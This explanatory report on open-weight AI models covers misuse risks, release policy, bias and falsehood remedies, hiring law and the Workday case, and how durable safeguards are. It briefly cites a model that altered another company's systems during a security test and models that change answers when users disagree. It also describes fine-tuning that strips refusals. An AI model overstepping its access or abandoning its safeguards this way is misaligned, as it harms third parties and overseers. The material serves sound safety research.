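Government-backed groups have produced large numbers of political articles and posts without AI, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did with 400 staff. The main defence is for social media companies to look for accounts that behave in a coordinated way, which works whether people or AI wrote the posts.

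The disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed showed that language models make writing cheaper, but it left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs more than writing. If writing took a fifth of a campaign's budget and a model did it for free, the same budget would pay for only 25% more of the same campaign (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

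Most of that saving comes from AI in general rather than from open models, and DC Weekly got it from a closed model. An open model also protects its user from losing an account, as Llama did for CopyCop, but that doesn't bring in readers.

The marginal risk for propaganda text therefore looks small, assuming that campaigns publish text and hope people read it. Conversations with a chatbot are more persuasive, so the risk would need to be reassessed if a campaign found a way to draw many voters into long ones.

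### Sexual deepfakes of private people

Here the offender often knows the victim and needs only a small audience, since a fake picture can do serious harm even if it reaches only a school class or a family.

This abuse existed before open generative models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The nonprofit StopNCII coordinates the removal of known images from large platforms, but it can do little about pictures in private chats.

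Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged the added risk considerable. Someone can fine-tune an open image model on pictures of one person and share the result, which lets people with no technical skill make new images of her. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, where no company checks the request. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the general-purpose models from spreading, but feasible to act against models built specifically for this abuse and against the people who distribute the images.

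How much risk an open model adds depends on how well closed services enforce their safeguards. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably assume that they would enforce them, but Grok later produced sexualised images on a huge scale. An open model mainly adds privacy for an offender who could otherwise use a service like that, but it adds the ability to make the images at all if closed services reliably refuse.

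The added risk also depends on which model is released. Another image generator no better than those already in circulation adds little, since nobody can withdraw the old ones. The first good open video model adds more, because it makes a new kind of abuse possible on a private computer.

Applying the same rule to all open models would therefore be wrong for at least one of these harms. A government that restricted them all because of deepfakes would take language models away from researchers and hospitals without much reducing propaganda. But the fact that propagandists gain little from open models doesn't justify leaving them all unrestricted, because people use some of them to make fake nude images of their classmates.

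Risk assessments also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The 2024 evidence therefore no longer shows that the added risk is low, although the new estimate doesn't prove that it is high, since defenders can use these models too.

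### What openness makes possible

Some research on misinformation has needed access to a model's weights. Waight and colleagues used them to continue pretraining Llama 2 on state media, which companies with closed models don't normally let outsiders do. DFRLab used them to search a base model for memorised Russian propaganda. In research on bias and toxicity, Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with enabling a 2023 study of how "quality" filters affect what a model learns.

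Published weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some studies need a model without safeguards. One group that wanted to simulate online behavior, including toxic comments, could not have used a model whose safeguards blocked them.

However, most bias audits don't need the weights. Gao and colleagues found the reversal in hiring bias by sending ordinary requests, which works equally well with closed models. The weights are most valuable for experiments that change a model to find out why it behaves as it does.

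Open models also have benefits outside research. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune a model for it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a small one and adapt it.

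Open models are also cheap. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports that they account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. If all the work were alike, open models would cost about a twelfth as much per task as closed ones. The real saving is probably smaller, because open models may get the easier tasks and people who run their own copies pay for hardware instead. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, and the figures come from a Mozilla report.

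Open release gives more people control over what a model may say. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, while anyone can change an open model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. But open release doesn't reduce a few companies' control over chips and data centres.

Researchers disagree about whether open release makes AI products more varied. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to make products less alike, whereas Tse and colleagues worry that products built on the same few open models will share those models' flaws. Either could happen, depending on what people customise. A law firm that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts, for example, will probably not change the model's biases about names.

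The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), signed by more than 200 organisations including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, sets out the commercial and security case for open weights. The signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

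Nobody has measured the total benefit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open models, so they used estimates for open-source software, including one that it will contribute about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. But software is a poor guide to the value of model weights. A fair comparison would also count only marginal benefits, those a closed service could not have supplied. Kapoor and colleagues' framework omits this step, and they say the framework alone can't settle whether to release a model.

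### Should developers publish their most capable models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting access doesn't address the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards whether or not its weights are public. He cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He also expects restrictions to drive people to smuggled chips, foreign providers and copies that nobody monitors. He would rather build controls into hardware, using chips that can verify what they are running, and create an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

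Closed models share this weakness, but their developers keep control of the altered model and can still filter its answers. Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere is indirect. He points to smuggled Nvidia chips and to employees using AI tools their companies had banned. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but neither involved restricted weights. Controls on new chips would not affect the laptops that already run image generators, although Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

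Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, favour a graduated approach to release. They think developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

Tse and colleagues describe how a developer could do this. The developer first fine-tunes its own model for harmful tasks to find out what a skilled attacker could get from it. It then places the model in one of three zones. A green model gets a full release, a yellow one a restricted or gradual release, and a red one no release until the developer has reassessed it. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

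Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an online service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the developer a chance to find faults while it can still fix them, but the developer can't take the weights back once they are published. This approach also relies on the developer to evaluate its own model.

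The zones are also hard to apply to open release. Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of risk depend partly on how well the society receiving a model can cope with misuse, but published weights become available to every society at once, including the least prepared.

The deeper disagreement is over what to do when evidence is missing. Özcan and colleagues say the developer must show that a release is safe. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that even the most advanced models should be open by default while people manage the uncertain risks. Withholding a model by mistake delays its benefits but can be corrected later, unlike releasing one by mistake, which is a good reason to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows.

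MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a government safety review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because its weights would be public.

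MacCarthy argues that a ban would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary users to find, though it would not stop every criminal. Most people get model weights through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, he says, and American law can reach both. He is answering the usual objection that a ban can't work because weights spread around the world within minutes. For companies outside American jurisdiction, he proposes cooperation with China.

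Krikorian doubts that such control reaches the people it is meant to stop. When a company revokes access to its model, it affects only its own customers, and a criminal can use another developer's open model. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether restricting a provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. But ease of use matters a great deal for some harms, as the abuse of Grok showed.

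Hedlin objects that an American ban would leave the world relying on Chinese open models. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. His plan depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove, and those are still unreliable.

A ban would work best on the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them, and worst on small image generators, where the evidence of added harm is strongest. MacCarthy's case is therefore stronger as a precaution against future cyberattacks or biological weapons than as a remedy for deepfakes.

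### What official bodies have concluded

In 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took on the study. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three options it considered: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

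NTIA (2024) chose monitoring and advised against restricting the open models then available. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult". NTIA's judgment concerned the models of mid-2024 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

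In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendation on open weights. They think the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For more capable models, they say developers should not publish weights without testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model and removes its safeguards.

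The White House took a more permissive approach in August 2026, exempting open models from its voluntary review of advanced models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, though open models may be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply.

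The government's reasoning is hard to assess because the framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. If the government exempted open models because they are less capable, a limit based on capability would have worked better than an exemption based on how a company distributes its model.

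### Small increases and a rising total

Marginal risk can be a misleading measure when developers release one model after another. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release seems acceptable by itself. Suppose each new model raised the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous level. After ten releases, the risk would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

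OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 shows how this can happen. The company tested the model by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, and decided to release it after finding that the fine-tuned version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They could have argued that their models added almost no risk because gpt-oss was already available.

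That argument would have been correct, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable open one is already in circulation. The objection shows that a series of reasonable decisions can add up to a total risk that nobody would have accepted in one step, but not that marginal risk is the wrong measure for a single decision. Comparing an open model with closed ones that have working safeguards is a separate mistake, because it leaves out the safeguards that open release removes.

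Tse and colleagues' proposed testing rule has a similar problem. It depends on how far a model is behind the best closed models, so as the closed models improve, a model of fixed ability moves from the strictest category to the lightest even though it can do just as much harm. They partly address this by setting some absolute limits and advising developers to review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

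Total risk doesn't have to rise with each release, because defences can improve too. A software company can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Someone whose photographs are online has no comparable way to protect herself from a better image generator. Assessors could compare each release with both the latest rival and a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in January 2025. They could also record how defences have changed since then. For propaganda text, the two comparisons might give similar results. For sexual video, a new model could seem to add little risk compared with last month's release but still be part of a large increase since 2025.

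## What reduces bias and falsehood in the models themselves?

Post-training has the best record of reducing name bias, and training models to answer "I don't know" has sharply reduced guessing. Each remedy leaves other errors in place, and most also reduce speed, coverage or the number of useful answers. Bias is also difficult to address because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a model is fair.

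### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The software passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
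| All applicants who pass | 50 of 100 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Qualified share of those who pass | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

The software is fair in the sense that equally qualified people have the same chance of passing in either group. But it selects fewer people from B, and a pass is weaker evidence that someone from B is qualified.

Closing one of these gaps can widen another. To raise the qualified share of those selected from B to 80% without rejecting more qualified people, the software would have to select only 6 of B's unqualified applicants instead of 14. It would then select 30% of B, so the selection gap would grow from 12 points to 20. An unqualified applicant from A would also be more than twice as likely to be selected as one from B. Selecting 50 people from B would close the selection gap, but B has only 30 qualified applicants, so at most 60% of those selected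 could be qualified.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) showed that this conflict is general. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants who pass, f the share of unqualified applicants who pass, and v the qualified share of those who pass. Chouldechova's version follows from the definitions:

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

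Suppose the share of applicants who are qualified differs between two groups. If screening software passes the same share of qualified applicants in both groups, and the applicants it passes are equally likely to be qualified in both, then it must pass a larger share of unqualified applicants in one group than in the other. The exception is software that never passes an unqualified applicant, which no real screener achieves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for software that gives scores instead of a yes or no.

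Technical improvements can't remove the conflict unless they make prediction nearly perfect, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The calculation also assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. If that judgment comes from past managers' ratings, any prejudice in the ratings distorts every row of the table except the selection rates.

### Remedies for bias

Developers can start by improving the training data. A less crude filter than C4's list of banned words would keep more text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), but the developer would need another way to remove abusive pages. Better data can't stop a model from exaggerating a real pattern, such as by portraying every worker in a mostly female job as a woman. Properly testing a change to the data requires repeating pretraining, so outsiders can rarely measure how much the change helps.

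Post-training is cheaper, and it is the most likely reason that newer models no longer favoured white names in Gao and colleagues' résumé audit. But most of these models favoured Black names instead, and the bias against dialect remained.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to train dialect bias out of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They recorded how it rated tweets in standard English, then trained it to give the AAVE versions the same ratings. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits, though the paper contradicts itself about which ones.

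The training worked less well when the model rated both versions together. The gap shrank for four traits, including rudeness and aggression, and grew for the other eight, including intelligence and laziness. The training targets came from tweets rated one at a time, and the effect of the training evidently didn't carry over to comparisons.

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. When Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly, the gap often shrank, sometimes more than with fine-tuning. But the result depended on the exact wording and varied from run to run.

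Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo had less success reducing sex bias in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. They tried adding an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly, and another to explain the answer, but neither consistently reduced the differences between the sexes. Asking for an explanation also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire applicants overall, so an instruction meant to improve fairness can change the outcome for all applicants.

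These results may understate how much the instructions reduced bias. Gerszberg and colleagues calculated bias from p-values, which measure the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size. With enough résumés, an instruction could halve a gap and still leave the bias score almost unchanged.

Deleting the name is a more reliable way to stop a model from reacting to it. The two résumés in a name-swap test are then identical, so any remaining difference in how the model rates them comes from randomness in the software. But other details carry the same information. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, lists Morehouse College on his résumé, and the plaintiffs argue that this could indicate his race, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Morehouse is a historically Black college. A gap in employment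 can similarly suggest an illness.

Hiring software can be biased even if it looks only at job qualifications, as Workday says its technology does, because qualifications can reveal traits such as race or age. Deleting every revealing detail would also delete much of what an employer needs to know. To check whether its software treats groups differently, an employer needs to record applicants' race and age and keep that information where the model can't use it.

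Human review helps only if a person sees the application. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey in which half of employers said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone looked at them. Reviewing the rejected applications would catch more mistakes but lose much of the time the tools save. Reviewers can also add their own bias, as recruiters did in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied.

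### Remedies for falsehood

A developer can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers during training. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of one point and 0.9 for a penalty of nine.

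A higher penalty also suppresses right answers. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, a 60% chance on each of another 20, and a 10% chance on each of the last 20.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71 | 29 |
| 1 point | 80 | 69 | 11 |
| 9 points | 60 | 57 | 3 |

The first penalty prevents 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones. Raising it to nine points prevents eight more wrong answers but loses 12 right ones. A legal adviser might accept that trade-off, but someone looking for ideas might not.

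The illustration assumes that the model can predict which questions it is likely to get right. Real models can do this at least partly, since OpenAI made its models guess much less often without losing accuracy. But a model that declines to answer when uncertain can still give a wrong answer when it is confident for a bad reason, such as a false web page in its input.

To address that problem, a company can restrict which pages its chatbot uses, either by blocking known propaganda sites or by allowing only approved sources. Blocking is the weaker method because false stories also appear on other sites, including mainstream ones, as the *SWARM* study found. An approved list would stop a planted page on an obscure subject, but it might leave the chatbot with nothing to say about that subject. It could also exclude a local newspaper that was the only outlet to report a story accurately.

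A company can also check an answer against its sources before showing it, much as Xu and colleagues did afterwards for Google's AI Overviews. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so checking every claim would add delay and expense. Deleting every claim that the sources didn't support would also remove some true ones.

A citation check tests whether an answer matches its sources, not whether it is true, and Agnoli and colleagues found that the two don't always coincide. The check would catch an invented quotation in a news summary, but not a medical error copied from an inaccurate page.

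Developers could also add fact-checks to the training data, so that a model learns a correction along with the rumour. The evidence for this is indirect. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state media suggests that a fairly small collection of fact-checks could have an effect. But a fact-check repeats the false claim in order to refute it, and a model might learn the claim better than the refutation. This method also can't help with rumours that begin after the training data is collected. A chatbot that searches the web can find a new fact-check as soon as someone publishes it.

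Asking the same question twice in separate conversations can show that a model is guessing. If the model gives equal probability to 20 possible years for the opening of a bridge, two answers will agree only one time in 20. If it gives 95% to the right year, they will agree about 90% of the time. Generating the second answer roughly doubles the computation, and a program that withholds every inconsistent answer will withhold some correct ones.

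Repeating a question doesn't expose a systematic mistake. A model that has learned a popular myth will probably repeat it, and two searches may return the same false page. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is less reliable than repeating the question, because some models change their answers when a user seems to disagree.

### What an audit has to include

An audit that only swaps names would have missed most of the remaining bias in newer models. A better audit would also vary dialect, colleges, employment gaps and signs of age, separately and in combination. It would test the product as the employer uses it, with the same instructions, cut-off and level of reasoning. If the product ranks applicants, the auditor also has to test how it compares them with each other.

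Auditors should test more than one kind of decision. Across all the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay bias against women.

Averages can also hide differences that cancel out, so Kondapally and colleagues calculated another average that ignored the direction of each difference. They also checked the model's probabilities, because a model can give two texts the same rating but be less confident about one of them. That could matter if software uses confidence to break ties.

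The same problem arises across employers. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an audit of its combined results while systematically screening out some groups. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If the same number of people from each group apply for each job, both groups have a combined selection rate of 50%, even though the tool treats a different group worse in each job.

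Tests with invented résumés can't show what happens to real applicants, so an auditor also needs the employer's records. It is harder to judge whether the employer's decisions were accurate, because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Any audit describes only the version of the model tested, so the auditor has to repeat it when the model changes.

### What the law requires of hiring tools

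New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, this ratio would be 38 / 50 = 0.76 for group B. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to correct a gap.

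The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so an employer could obey the law fully and still use software that marks down older applicants. The law's main benefit is that it makes some results public. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and that the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

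The EU's AI Act will require more once its rules for high-risk systems apply. These systems include some hiring software, such as certain tools for screening CVs and assessing candidates, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026). Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and register their systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 10 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, will also require them to examine their training and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination.

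These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Existing discrimination law still applies.

The treatment of older systems could leave a large gap in the EU AI Act's coverage. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that hiring software on the market before December 2, 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The Commission's page still gives August 2, 2026 as the cut-off, so a tool launched in early 2027 would be exempt under Orrick's reading but covered under the Commission's. Orrick is describing the amended law, so the Commission may not have updated its page.

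The amendment also lets more developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they protect the data. The duty to look for bias comes from Article 10, not the amendment, and applies only to high-risk systems.

### The Workday case

American courts may settle some of these questions sooner. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The court dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let his claim of "disparate impact" proceed, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Testing this kind of claim is closer to comparing selection rates than to swapping names.

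Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers choose whom to hire. The court had already let the applicants argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, partly because its software allegedly made so much of the decision, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

The ruling of June 22, 2026 went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants who live outside California can use its law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The judge also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. She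 dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

An earlier order shows how hard it will be to prove that the software discriminates. On May 29, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data is privileged because Workday's own lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs what it found. The three advise other companies to arrange their testing the same way, which would keep more audits secret. The court also did not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, so the plaintiffs have to seek them elsewhere.

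More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions that could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

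That comparison is weak evidence for Workday. In 2024, employers using its system received 356 million applications and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications fail with or without AI, so a list of rejections can't show whether a feature changed anyone's chances. The plaintiffs have the same problem and need selection rates for large groups to prove their case. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

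### What users of an open model can change

Someone who runs an open model can apply nearly all of these remedies without the developer's help.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the pretraining data | The developer | Train the model further on other text |
| Fine-tuning against bias or guessing | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Fine-tune it again, or remove the LoRA weights |
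| Adding instructions to the prompt | Anyone who runs the model | Delete the instructions |
| Hiding names, restricting sources, checking citations or asking twice | Whoever builds the product | Switch off that part of the software |

Users of a closed model can apply the last two remedies, and the second if the company offers fine-tuning. But the company may replace the model, which would make an audit out of date. An employer with its own copy of an open model can keep the version it tested. Its auditors can also read the model's exact probabilities, which many closed services don't provide in full.

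The employer then has to maintain the remedies itself. Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, and could plausibly also weaken the effects of training against bias or guessing. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own job descriptions should therefore repeat the audit afterwards, even if it didn't mean to change how the model treats applicants.

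## Which safeguards survive the release of a model's weights?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has withstood researchers' attempts to undo it longer than any other safeguard. Filters and trained refusals give much weaker protection, so a developer also has to test a model carefully before deciding whether to publish it. These measures work best for specialised scientific knowledge and less well against bias and propaganda, which come from material and skills that a useful model needs.

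### Why filters and refusals are weak protection

A filter is a separate program, so people who run their own copy of a model can leave it out without making the model work any worse.

Refusals are harder to leave out, because training puts them into the weights. But that training mostly changes a model's responses rather than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison may still contain everything it learned about poisons in pretraining.

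Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy trained to comply with unsafe requests refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Thinking Machines likewise wrote of its own open models, called Inkling, that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*). In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that people had altered about 7,000 models on Hugging Face to remove their safeguards.

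### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer removes documents about it from the pretraining data. If the model never learns the subject, later training can't simply uncover it, and someone would have to teach the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering knowledge related to biological threats out of training data, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program first searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then sort the rest into dangerous subjects and ordinary biology.

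The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document the first had flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% of those for a final phase. A milder version used the second check in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Such tests can mislead: always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, which required the model to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

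To test how long the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. (In each step, the software processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights once.) Fine-tuning on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken refusals, did not restore the missing knowledge either.

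That is still a small amount of training, about 0.05% of the tokens in the original run. The researchers note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, because the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much this would slow a real attacker.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A person who already has the right document needs the model less, but might still want help understanding it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for information in their field better than beginners do, but know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

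A second experiment suggests that filtering could work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news story about a hospital could then stay in the data without its one sentence about a treatment. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

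slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model tested, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold when filtering by token and 30-fold when filtering by document. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. But it had only 1.8 billion weights, while leading open models have hundreds of times as many, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

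### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not mask their abilities. The two models scored similarly on the biology tests, so the cuts had no clear effect.

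The two results are consistent, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject completely while OpenAI mostly reduced the amount. Halving the number of papers about a virus in the training data may still leave plenty for a model to learn from. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is better evidence of what filtering can do, because they trained otherwise identical models with and without it, whereas OpenAI compared two finished products that could differ in other ways. OpenAI's result is a warning that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even when the filtering achieved very little. Casper and colleagues add that model documentation often omits how much data a developer removed, so outsiders can't tell thorough filtering from weak filtering.

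O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite scientific texts to make them wrong, then mixed the false versions into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

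### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering a finished model's training data means repeating pretraining, which is very expensive for a leading model. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. They aim to change the weights so thoroughly that restoring a harmful ability takes about as much work as teaching it from scratch. One method, circuit breaking, uses further training to scramble a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject while leaving its processing of other subjects unchanged.

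These defences have not lasted long when other people tested them. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best methods in outside tests have lasted only several hundred steps. Part of that gap comes from comparing examples with steps. At the 16 examples per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps involve 4,800 examples. The protection is still modest. In his talk, Casper gave a lower range, from a few dozen steps to a couple of hundred at best. According to the UK AI Security Institute, undoing current methods takes minutes.

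Methods that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that "unlearning", another such method, hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They also describe an attempt to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during pretraining, so the developer can leave those parts out of the release. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

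Resistance training may still be useful alongside filtering. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous information in their input, which filtering had failed to do. Models with both defences resisted the attacks best overall, but none withstood every combination of attacks.

### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

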